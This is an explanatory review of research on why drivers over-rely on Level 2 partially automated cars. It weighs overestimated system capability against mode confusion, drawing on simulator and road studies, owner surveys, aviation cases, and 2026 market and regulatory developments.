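# Why drivers over-rely on partially automated cars: overestimated capability, mode confusion, and how to tell them apart

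## What partial automation asks of the driver, and what counts as misuse

Partial driving automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers a car and controls its speed while the driver supervises. It is now common in new cars. The driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the system when it goes wrong. Drivers do not always do so, and crash investigators have found people who let the system run and did not notice when it reached its limits. Researchers disagree about why. Drivers may overestimate what the system can do, lose track of which mode it is in, or know what the task requires and neglect it.

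Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, ask how much an observer can infer from what a driver does. In their example, a driver using a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel picks up the phone to read and answer a text from a spouse.

At least three beliefs could explain the driver's reply to the message. The driver may know that the car is in Level 2 but think it can cope alone for as long as the reply takes. The driver may think the car is in a more capable mode that permits texting. Or the driver may make neither mistake and simply think the message matters more than the road at that moment. Plum and Shi offer only mode confusion and deliberate choice as explanations for their driver. They include overestimation of the system, which they call overtrust, in their wider list of influences on behaviour.

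### Who steers, who watches and who steps in

The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. It has six levels, from 0 to 5, and a human driver still has a role in levels 0 to 3.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no automation) | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 (driver assistance) | Car does one of the two, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
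| 2 (partial automation) | Car | Driver | Driver, at any moment |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Car, under set conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |

A Level 0 car may still sound a warning or brake in an emergency. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front, is the familiar example of Level 1. Level 2 adds steering. The Level 2 driver must monitor the surroundings continuously and be ready to take control at any moment, according to *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Dutch road authority on how to assess the displays and controls of automated cars. At Level 3 the driver may turn to something else, but must respond when the car signals them to take over.

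The driver's job changes between Level 2 and Level 3, but the two levels look almost the same from the driver's seat. In both, the car keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead without the driver using the pedals.

Hands-free Level 2 makes the two look even more alike. With a hands-on system, the driver is supposed to keep hold of the wheel. With a hands-free system, the driver can let go, usually while a camera checks that their eyes are on the road. Plum and Shi, who cite General Motors as one maker of these systems, stress that the hands-free driver is still fully responsible for supervising. The driver still has to notice a stopped lorry that the car has missed, then get both hands back on the wheel before steering round it.

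### Operating conditions, take-over requests and changes of mode

Every such system is designed for particular roads, speeds, traffic and weather. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain, which can be narrow. Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system for which Mercedes-Benz won German approval at the end of 2021, let drivers watch videos or play games. But the version that 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes worked only on congested stretches of motorway, at up to 64 km/h, in daylight and clear weather, and where the car had a detailed map.

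At Level 3, the car monitors those limits. When conditions fall outside them, it issues a take-over request, the signal that the driver must resume driving. A Level 2 car may well beep too, but the driver cannot wait for the beep. Van der Ploeg and colleagues give the example of heavy rain, which can impair the car's sensors while the driver assumes that it detects objects in all weather. At Level 2, the driver has to judge whether the rain has become too heavy.

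A mode is the automation's state at a given moment, such as manual, Level 2 or Level 3. The driver can change it on purpose with a button or stalk, or with the pedals, sometimes without meaning to. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the assistance off, whereas pressing the accelerator overrides the speed control only while the foot stays down. In Texas, the driver of a Tesla Model 3 ran into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator, found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Tesla's Autopilot system.

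The system can also leave a mode by itself, for example when lane markings fade or dirt covers a camera. Pilots faced this problem long before drivers did. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a pilot who assumes the autopilot is managing altitude when it has switched to another mode because conditions changed. A driver who is looking at a phone when the car stops steering could similarly believe that it is still steering.

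### What drivers know and how far they trust the system

A driver's mental model of the system is their understanding of what it does, when it does it and where it fails. Drivers build this model from available sources such as the manual, the dealer, the system's marketing name and months of uneventful commuting. The model can be wrong in places and still work well on most days.

Researchers distinguish two types of knowledge about a car's modes. General mode knowledge, or Type 1, is knowing which modes the car has and what each one does. Current-mode knowledge, or Type 2, is knowing which mode is active now. Van der Ploeg and colleagues trace the distinction to work that Monk published in 1986. Plum and Shi place that work among studies of text editors, where one key can do different things in different modes.

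A driver can be wrong about whether a system is running without being wrong about what it can do, or the reverse. *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late because he wrongly believes the distance-keeping system is active. That driver may understand the system thoroughly and be wrong only about whether it is running. Another driver may know the system is running but wrongly assume that it recognises every kind of obstacle. Only the first driver has mode confusion in the narrow sense, though van der Ploeg and colleagues use the term for both.

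Trust is a readiness to depend on the system when there is something to lose. In the 2004 review usually cited on the subject, John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude and call it calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. SWOV applies the same test to cars. Too much trust can lead to hazardous use, while drivers with too little leave the feature off and lose any safety benefit it had.

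*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) reviewed decades of research that helps explain how trust becomes miscalibrated. The research covered many kinds of automation, but little of it concerned cars like today's. New users have almost nothing to observe, so they start from their general expectations of machines. They next try to judge how competent the system is, which people do notoriously badly. After that, predictability matters most. People will mostly keep using automation that errs up to about 30% of the time, provided that the errors occur at a steady rate and in ways they can foresee. This suggests that drivers will place a good deal of trust in a car that behaves the same way on every commute, whether or not it can handle a junction it has not yet encountered.

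Even a perfect measure of trust would not predict what a driver will do. Drnec and colleagues cite people who reported high trust in a system but chose to work manually, and others who reported low trust but relied on poor automation, particularly when they had too much else to do.

### Misuse and over-reliance

In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined misuse of automation as over-reliance that can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. This definition doesn't require intent. Drnec and colleagues, drawing on later work, connect misuse with two lapses of attention. Automation bias is a readiness to accept what the machine reports because checking takes effort. Complacency, as they describe it, is monitoring that falls short of what the task needs. Neither has to be deliberate, although their review notes that people under heavy workload often consciously choose to rely on automation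 they know is imperfect.

Later papers define "misuse" differently. Plum and Shi reserve it for the driver who knows the mode and texts regardless, and they cite the 1997 paper for this narrower sense. Van der Ploeg and colleagues apply it to any use that the manufacturer or service provider did not intend. (They have a separate term, "abuse", for driving while incapable of taking over if the need arises.) So a driver who texts believing that the car allows it commits misuse under van der Ploeg and colleagues' definition but not under Plum and Shi's. Comparing rates of misuse across studies therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

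Over-reliance is the safer word because it describes a behaviour, supervising less than the active mode requires, and leaves the cause open. Drnec and colleagues favour behavioural terms for much the same reason, and use "reliance" to mean taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. A Level 3 system permits drivers to do this within its operating conditions, but doing it with a Level 2 system is over-reliance.

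Over-reliance can come from a false belief, as in overestimation and mode confusion, or from a choice, as in knowing neglect. A driver can hold a false belief without over-relying. Someone who thinks the car can handle anything may still watch the road out of habit or because a passenger is nervous.

### What private buyers can get in late 2026

Level 2 systems are widely available. In China, 70.5% of new passenger cars had one by July 2026, according to a ministry official quoted in People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). The best-known example in the United States is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and the driver is responsible at all times, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Tesla has advertised it with a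 93-year-old driver, but the company's fine print requires that driver to watch the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the original name misleading, Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

Mercedes's MB.Drive Assist Pro, one of the newest Level 2 systems, drives from the start of a trip to its destination, changing lanes, turning at junctions and responding to traffic lights. It reached China first, and Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that an early-access programme begins in selected California cities in December 2026. King (2026) labels it "Level 2++" in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, but the SAE scale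 has no such level. The driver has the same duty as with any other Level 2 system, and 凤凰网 reports that this one requires hands on the wheel as well as eyes on the road.

Mercedes and BMW, meanwhile, have pulled back from Level 3. Mercedes left Drive Pilot off the new S-Class launched in January 2026, and then off the revised EQS, because owners had little need of it and seldom used it, according to 凤凰网. BMW has done something similar with the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, although it is still developing the technology (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). General Motors has promised a system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, but it will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

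China is moving towards Level 3, though so far through trials. Its industry ministry approved two models in December 2025, and one of them, a BAIC Arcfox, is running in a pilot fleet on designated routes, according to People's Daily Online. Volkswagen has a permit to test Level 3 on public roads in Hefei and is aiming for 2027, but the permit does not allow it to sell Level 3 cars (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). The final text of the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems became public only around the start of September (TechNode, 2026, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*).

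One car can offer both Level 2 and Level 3. In June 2024 BMW announced that it was the first manufacturer to win approval for the combination, and Plum and Shi cite that announcement as evidence that drivers now face several modes in one vehicle. Cars sold with both are presumably still on the road, but a private buyer who wants a new one in late 2026 has few options, perhaps none. This limits the possible explanations for the texting driver, who can mistake Level 2 for Level 3 only in a car that has Level 3 or that the driver thinks has it. Drivers of any Level 2 car can still believe that the system is on when it is off.

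### Why the cause matters

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Drivers who overestimate the system need to learn where it fails, and carmakers can help with plainer names, better instruction and displays that show what the sensors have not detected. Learning the system's limits will not help much if drivers lose track of the mode. For that problem, carmakers have to make the active mode unmistakable, and having fewer modes might also help.

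Drivers who know the mode and the limits but pick up the phone anyway need a different remedy, such as a camera that detects the phone or a system that locks them out after repeated lapses. A regulator who orders brighter mode icons because drivers are texting will achieve very little if those drivers already knew which mode they were in.

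## The case that drivers overestimate what the system can do

Researchers who think drivers over-rely on the system because they overestimate it describe four steps, of which the first has the best evidence. First, product names, advertising and media coverage raise expectations before the first drive. Weeks of trouble-free driving then seem to confirm those expectations. Next, drivers forget limits they read about but never ran into. Finally, they see little reason to check on the car and do so less often.

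### How the belief forms

Drivers form their first mental model of the system from the media, other people and their own disposition, according to the research review *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023). Car dealers also influence it. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, cite a study in which researchers interviewed salespeople for six car brands around Boston without revealing their purpose. Many of the salespeople gave poor or wrong information about safety-critical systems.

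Drivers can correct a false first impression of a system by using it. In 2013 Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was accurate, one left out possible problems, and one added problems that do not exist. The participants then used the system on three simulator drives over six weeks. At first they disagreed widely about what it could do, but their beliefs became more accurate as they drove. Those whose description had left out the problems trusted the system less after each drive and ended up trusting it least of the three groups.

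That result seems to count against the overestimation account, because experience corrected the error. But drivers can only learn from problems they encounter, and some problems are rare on real roads. In 2015, Beggiato and three colleagues had 15 first-time users read the manual for adaptive cruise control and then drive the same public route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off by the fifth, after about three and a half hours of driving. Limits that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models of the system.

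Fifteen people is a small sample, and adaptive cruise control is only Level 1, so extending the result to cars that also steer is an inference, though a reasonable one. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure experience by the variety of situations a driver has met as well as by distance. By that measure, a commuter who has covered 20,000 km on one quiet motorway still has little experience. They think more driving can mislead drivers but can also help, because experience can improve their guesses about situations they have not yet met.

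### One car under two names

In 2019, Singer and Jenness tested the effect of marketing in a study on a public road for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. They recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a Level 2 car. Everyone drove the same 2018 Cadillac, with its badges covered, using General Motors' hands-free system, Super Cruise. On mapped motorways, the system could then keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but it could not change lanes or swerve round an obstacle.

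The researchers randomly gave each person one of two versions of the introductory material. One called the system DriveAssist and stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other called it AutonoDrive and stressed its abilities and the work it saved. Both gave the same basic safety information and said nothing false, but they differed in emphasis and tone. The DriveAssist guide had a photograph of a driver with hands in lap, close to the wheel, while the AutonoDrive guide showed one smiling with hands behind head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he reached the system's limitations, which he read quickly and flatly.

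Within each version, a third of the participants read a printed guide, a third watched a video and a third rode along while a researcher demonstrated the system. They all answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles of motorway in roughly 35 minutes, and then answered another.

After the training, 88 of the 90 participants chose the correct description of the driver's role, which was that hands and feet could leave the controls but the driver had to watch the road and be ready to act at all times. But the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident than the other group that the car would control itself in seven of 18 driving situations, including a toll booth with a 10 mph limit, which the system could not handle. It was also more confident that the car would act to avoid a collision in all eight collision scenarios.

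Other differences appeared during the drive or remained after it:

| Measure | DriveAssist group | AutonoDrive group |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not respond to vehicles at its sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Share of sampled driving time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Share of sampled driving time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
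| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

A driver can know that she must supervise the car and still be wrong about what it can do. Nearly everyone in the AutonoDrive group accepted that they had to watch the road, yet more than half thought the car would respond to vehicles beside it. A driver who accepts the rule can still think, at a particular moment, that the car will drive safely if she looks down. The AutonoDrive group was also more willing to drive faster than usual, eat or hold a phone conversation while the system was on.

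In that group, 42% recognised that the name exaggerated what the car could do, but the group as a whole still overestimated it. Singer and Jenness suggest that branding may influence people even when they recognise that it is misleading. That may be so, but they compared whole groups, so the people who overestimated the car may not be the 42% who recognised the exaggeration.

The researchers expected a drive to bring the two groups closer together, and afterwards the groups differed on only three of the eight collision scenarios. But they had converged in the wrong direction, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident on five of the eight while the AutonoDrive group had not changed significantly on any. The share of the DriveAssist group who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve if its set speed was too high rose from 27% to 62%. Almost nothing on the route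 could have confirmed or refuted such beliefs. Singer and Jenness think a good overall impression of the drive may have led people to trust abilities that it never tested. If so, half an hour of smooth driving undid some of the benefit of the cautious material.

However, the experiment changed the name, pictures, wording and tone together, so nobody can tell how much the name contributed. No group received neutral material, so the AutonoDrive version may have raised expectations, the DriveAssist version may have lowered them, or both.

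The study also provides much less evidence about how drivers supervised the car than about what they believed it could do. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so letting go of the wheel was not over-reliance, and the published measures do not include where drivers looked. The best test of whether drivers were ready to take over came when the car reached the end of its mapped road and handed back control without advance notice. About a fifth of the drivers in that analysis took more than four seconds to take the wheel, but the difference between the DriveAssist and AutonoDrive groups was not significant. A researcher in the passenger seat often told slow drivers to take over, and some may have been waiting for that instruction.

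Watching a demonstration affected what people did more than what they said they believed. Those who had seen one kept their feet away from the pedals 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people who had read the guide and 49% for those who had watched the video. They were also the least likely to take back control within four seconds. Yet their answers about the car's abilities differed little from everyone else's, so this kind of confidence may be hard to detect with a questionnaire.

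### The dispute over product names

Two public surveys cited by Singer and Jenness looked at names more directly. Nees found in 2018 that consumers associated "Autopilot" with higher levels of automation than the names of other Level 2 systems. Teoh found in 2020 that people were more likely to consider various non-driving activities safe with a system called Autopilot than with Level 2 systems under other names. Both results concern first impressions, which owners have time to correct, but the AutonoDrive group's errors persisted after a drive, which suggests that owners may not learn quickly.

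Regulators have objected to names on similar grounds. In 2022, California's motor-vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Tesla dropped the name Full Self-Driving in Europe after Germany objected, but Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as an effort to win approval for the system, so it does not amount to an admission that drivers had misunderstood. Lambert reports that the name is unchanged in the United States.

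According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, a US federal appeals court broke up a class action by people who said Tesla had deceived them into believing that its cars could fully drive themselves. The court found no proof that everyone in the class had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The ruling leaves open whether the statement misled those who did see it.

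Researchers have the same difficulty outside the laboratory, because drivers have seen different advertisements and headlines and talked to different salespeople. One way around it would be to survey the same owners before and after the European renaming, asking what their cars can do. This would come closer to isolating the name's effect than Singer and Jenness could, as long as Tesla did not change the software or the instructions at the same time.

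### What owners believe about their own cars

The most often quoted figures on overestimation come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Its *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, roughly 200 for each. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, as were 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of users of ProPILOT Assist, the Nissan and Infiniti system.

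The institute's president, David Harkey, took the answers as a sign that early adopters still poorly understood the technology's limits. IIHS also suggested that marketing had contributed to the gap between the brands. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers taking their hands off the wheel to clap along to a song, whereas the name ProPILOT Assist implies that the system is only helping.

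A critic could fairly object that comfort is a weak measure of what drivers believe.

Some owners may know the limits and be comfortable anyway, because nothing has gone wrong so far or because they don't mind the risk. Their comfort would then reflect knowing neglect rather than overestimation. A driver can also feel comfortable and still watch the road.

Owners also choose their brand, and someone who wants a car that drives itself is more likely to buy one with a system called Autopilot, so the belief may have come before the purchase. The groups differed in other ways too. Most Super Cruise owners were men and most were over 50, while ProPILOT Assist owners were about evenly split between the sexes and more varied in age. Super Cruise was also the only one of the three systems designed for long stretches of hands-free driving, which may make a car feel self-driving regardless of what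 the commercials show.

Many of the respondents also said they had been forced to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected. Evidently some drivers remain overconfident even after meeting the system's limits, so inexperience with those limits is probably not the only cause of overconfidence.

*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a later survey from the same institute, asked more factual questions. Between August 2023 and March 2024, it tested whether 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars understood what happens when they turn the wheel slightly while the system is on. The Ford and Nissan systems keep helping to steer, but the Tesla and General Motors systems of that time switched lane-centring off. Only the General Motors system could switch it back on by itself, once the driver had re-centred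 the car.

Most owners in all four groups thought their car kept helping. The Tesla and General Motors owners who thought this overestimated their systems, which lacked that ability. This belief can also lead a driver who has just nudged the wheel to think the car is still steering when it is not.

Owners were also confused about hands-free driving, with some overestimating their systems and others underestimating them. Although Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel, 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought their systems allowed them to drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer. But 59% of General Motors owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their hands-free systems were not designed for extended hands-free use. Overestimation explains only the Tesla and Nissan owners' errors, and many owners seem simply not to know what their cars do.

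The survey also gives little support to the idea that a modest name keeps drivers cautious. About a third of Nissan owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel all or most of the time, about the same share as in the other three groups. The survey's questions differed from the 2022 questions, so this isn't evidence that Nissan owners have changed.

Mueller and colleagues then showed the owners a video of their own make of car coming up behind a pickup truck whose trailer was swerving in and out of the next lane. Asked who would steer better there, 40% of Tesla owners chose Autopilot and 33% chose themselves. In the other groups, 29% to 33% chose the system. Yet 75% of the Tesla owners said they would have both hands on the wheel. As in the Cadillac experiment, people were highly confident in the car but still intended to stay ready.

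These are still self-reports. The sample also probably knew more than the average owner, because people had to find the right symbols in a picture of the dashboard display to take part, and 1,491 failed. The cars were from model year 2023 or earlier, so they predate the point-to-point systems now on sale.

### From belief to supervision

Experimenters can test whether trust affects drivers' behaviour by changing how much they trust a system. Körber, Baseler and Bengler did this in a German driving simulator in 2018, with 40 participants and a 17-minute motorway drive. Some participants read an introduction that promoted trust in the system, and others read one that lowered it. The first group looked less at the road and more at a side task. When the drivers had to take over to avoid an obstacle, the first group took 1.15 seconds longer on average. Six drivers in the first group hit the obstacle,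 compared with none in the other group.

This is good evidence that an introduction can change attention and even cause simulated crashes. But the simulated car was Level 3, so participants who looked away were not over-relying on it. The evidence doesn't establish whether the same introduction would overcome a Level 2 driver's sense of duty.

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each driver was responsible for supervising a car that followed another car almost perfectly for 30 minutes. The lead car then swerved to reveal either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

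In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions and no reminders to pay attention. The car braked for an obstacle by itself. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

In the other two experiments the car did not brake, so the driver had to act. The researchers also gave the drivers much more help. The 16 people in the second experiment read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility, and the car warned them if they looked away for too long. The 60 people in the third had half an hour of training, usually in a classroom, which explained that the car could not detect objects in the road. Half of them were also reminded to hold the wheel.

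The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the car required it, their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Five of 16 drivers crashed in the second experiment and 16 of 60 in the third, so the detailed training made little visible difference. Holding the wheel did not help either. Nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without them.

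Drivers' explanations suggest that they overestimated the system. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several had expected the car to brake or steer, and one driver in the second experiment did nothing "because I trusted the car". On a seven-point scale, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, while those who did not crash rated it at 3.8.

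Victor and colleagues argue that the drivers in these crashes saw the obstacle but wrongly predicted how the car would respond. Neither ignorance of the rules nor a long look at a phone easily explains the crashes. A driver can therefore overestimate the system while appearing to supervise it, and an eye-tracking camera would not detect the problem.

These findings call for caution, partly because the drivers rated their trust after the event, when trust was a convenient explanation for having done nothing. They also knew they were in an experiment, with two test leaders in the car, and some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had actively decided not to intervene. Inattention may also have played some part, since drivers who crashed in the third experiment were more likely than the others to have glanced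 away during the final 15 seconds. Some drivers may also have looked at the obstacle without taking it in, although Victor and colleagues consider a wrong prediction more likely.

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers over repeated trips. In a Munich simulator, 45 people used a hands-free Level 2 system on a city commute five times, with a day or two between drives. For 22 of them, the system worked flawlessly until near the end of the last drive. On every drive, the other 23 met five situations the system couldn't handle, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain. Each time, a warning to take over came four seconds before the system switched off. A gaze-tracking system based on current European rules and test standards warned both groups when they looked away for too long.

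Near the end of the fifth drive, the car approached a construction barrier and did nothing, without warning the driver. Drivers who had never encountered one of the system's limits took longer to react. Nineteen of them reacted only after passing a speed-limit sign 50 metres before the barrier, and eight of those 19 hit the barrier or came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it. Among drivers who had encountered limits, 15 reacted that late, and four of them hit the barrier or came that close. Two drivers who had never encountered a limit crashed, as did one who had. Drivers who had encountered limits also reported less trust in the system.

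This fits the idea that trouble-free driving leads people to overestimate the system, but does not prove it. Nkusi and colleagues measured trust and did not ask what people thought the car could do. They also ran the two groups as separate studies, months apart, so people were not assigned to them at random. Most participants were young men. Drivers in both groups spent about 20% of their total time looking away from the road, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives, perhaps because the warnings kept it down.

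The drivers who had experienced the system's limits spent more time looking at the instrument display. Nkusi and colleagues interpret this as better monitoring. It could also mean that the drivers had learned to wait for the car to warn them, which would be a dangerous habit in a Level 2 car. But they also reacted faster to a failure that came without warning, which supports the first interpretation.

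Nkusi and colleagues cite four-week trials on real roads in which drivers using Level 2 became more likely over time to be distracted and to take their hands off the wheel. The cars had systems from 2017. Growing confidence might explain the change, but drivers might also have become bored or learned how much the system allowed. If overestimation is the explanation, drivers of newer cars will have fewer chances to discover their mistake, because better systems reach their limits less often in ordinary use.

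## The case that drivers lose track of which mode is active

The overestimation account concerns what drivers think the system can do while it is on. Researchers who stress mode confusion focus on the possibility that it has switched off without the driver noticing. Some of them also use the term for wider misunderstandings of the driver's role, but here it means only losing track of whether the system is on.

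### From text editors to airliners

In 1981 the psychologist Donald Norman included the mode error in a classification of everyday slips. A person makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode of a device while the device is in another. For example, someone who types a sentence into a text editor that is waiting for commands may delete a paragraph. Norman later warned designers that people make more errors when the same action does different things in different modes.

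A text editor changes mode only when its user does something. In 1995 Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots, argued that this was no longer true of advanced automation. An airliner's flight management system can change mode when the pilot presses a button, but also when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude or is about to enter an unsafe state. The pilot therefore has to keep track of the changes and, ideally, anticipate them, which Sarter and Woods called mode awareness.

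They also noticed that people who lose track of the mode can make a new kind of error, which is failing to act. A text editor's user has to press the wrong key to make a mode error, but a pilot can make one by doing nothing, because the aircraft carries on by itself and the pilot sees no reason to step in. A driver who fails to steer because she thinks the car is steering makes the same kind of error.

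Some of the evidence came from a simulator experiment with 20 airline pilots, all of whom had far more training than a driver gets from a car dealer. During an aborted take-off, 13 of them did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines, so they did not disconnect it. Three others could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge during the take-off. Only four responded correctly, and one of them said he was just following standard procedure.

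Sarter and Woods also discussed the 1990 crash of an airliner at Bangalore. The pilot had selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already set. Selecting a lower altitude that close to the target put the aircraft into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew did not discover the mode change until ten seconds before impact.

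### Why people miss a change of mode

People lose track of modes most easily when several modes share the same controls. The Bangalore aircraft could enter that descent mode in three ways. One was selecting a lower altitude, but this triggered the mode only when the aircraft was already near its target, so the pilot had to know the current mode to predict what the control would do. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists difficulty predicting a mode's behaviour as a cause of mode problems, along with misidentifying the mode and not understanding what it does.

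People also check the display when they expect a change. If the machine changes mode by itself, or as a side effect of something they did, they have no particular reason to look.

The display may do little to attract drivers' attention when the mode changes. In the simulator experiment, the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed during the final descent, and the matching symbols disappeared from the pilots' main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. A disappearing symbol is a poor warning, but a car may mark the end of automated steering in much the same way, by greying out or removing an icon.

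A driver has even more reason to miss the icon, because she is supposed to be watching the road. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues call this a paradox of Level 2 in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* (2018). Drivers who no longer have to steer may take in more of the traffic, but if they look at the instruments less, they know less about what the car is doing.

### How a light touch can leave nobody steering

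In a car the whole sequence can take a few seconds. Suppose a driver on a motorway is using a hands-free Level 2 system. She nudges the wheel to give a lorry more room, then lets go. In some cars that nudge ends the automated steering but leaves the speed control on. An icon changes, perhaps with a chime, while she is looking at the lorry. The road is straight, so the car stays in its lane for a moment with nobody steering, and she feels nothing to suggest that the system has stopped steering until the car goes straight on at the next bend.

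This driver may have been supervising as well as Level 2 requires. But the car has dropped to Level 1, where she has to steer, so she is now over-relying on it without having relaxed. A strength of the mode-confusion account is that it can explain how a careful driver with modest expectations of the car ends up in danger.

The same action by the driver can switch off different functions in different cars. *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) compared the owner's manuals of nine cars from the 2021 to 2023 model years, each from a different maker. Pressing the brake switched off the speed control in all nine, but the automated steering in only some. Turning the wheel switched off the automated steering in five and the speed control in none. In some cars, the accelerator switched a function off only if the driver held it down for a long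 time. A driver who learns one car's rules and then hires another car could easily apply the wrong ones.

### What researchers have seen on public roads

In 2020, Wilson and four colleagues reported on 21 people who drove a Level 2 car on a public highway in ordinary traffic. The drivers accidentally switched the automation off many times because they had trouble with the physical controls. In some of these cases, they still believed the car was in automated mode when they were responsible for driving. The researchers attributed this partly to weak cues about the mode change and the current mode. The drivers nonetheless trusted the technology more after the drive than before it.

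Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) report in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* that drivers in that study often noticed a change of mode from the car's speed, for instance when it failed to slow down as they expected, rather than from the display. They could miss an accidental deactivation even when a sound accompanied the visual signal. If drivers rely on speed as their cue, they should be especially likely to miss the change when a nudge of the wheel turns off only the automated steering. However, drivers' accidental use of the controls came early in the drives, so practice probably reduces it.

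Banks and colleagues filmed 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads in Warwickshire, England, for about 40 minutes each. The car ran version 7 of Autopilot, now very old software. All 12 had used adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance before. The researchers counted a mode confusion whenever a driver said the car was in one mode while it was in another. They found five cases among four drivers, and in each case the driver thought Autopilot was on when it was off.

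One of those drivers wanted to see whether Autopilot would take the car off the carriageway. The driver signalled and kept both hands hovering by the wheel, ready to take over. A small steering input then switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing. When the car failed to leave the carriageway, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." The experiment was risky, and although the driver was alert and prepared for Autopilot to fail, they wrongly believed it was still on.

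Another driver tried to switch Autopilot on with the stalk, then let go of the wheel although the display showed that the car was still in manual mode. The driver looked at the display more closely and quickly took the wheel back.

In twelve 40-minute drives, about eight hours in total, Banks and colleagues recorded roughly one case of mode confusion per hour and a half of driving. That isn't a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

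The drives came from an experiment on handing over control, in which researchers repeatedly prompted drivers to switch between manual driving and Autopilot. The switching gave drivers more chances to lose track of which mode was active, but the count left out confused drivers who said nothing.

Banks and colleagues also use the term "mode confusion" for an episode in which a driver didn't touch the wheel for 77 seconds. A written warning appeared after 60 seconds and a tone sounded 15 seconds later, but the driver seemed puzzled and took the wheel only when the safety driver intervened. Autopilot was on the whole time, and nothing suggests that the driver thought otherwise. The driver had missed a warning, which is a different problem from mistaking the mode.

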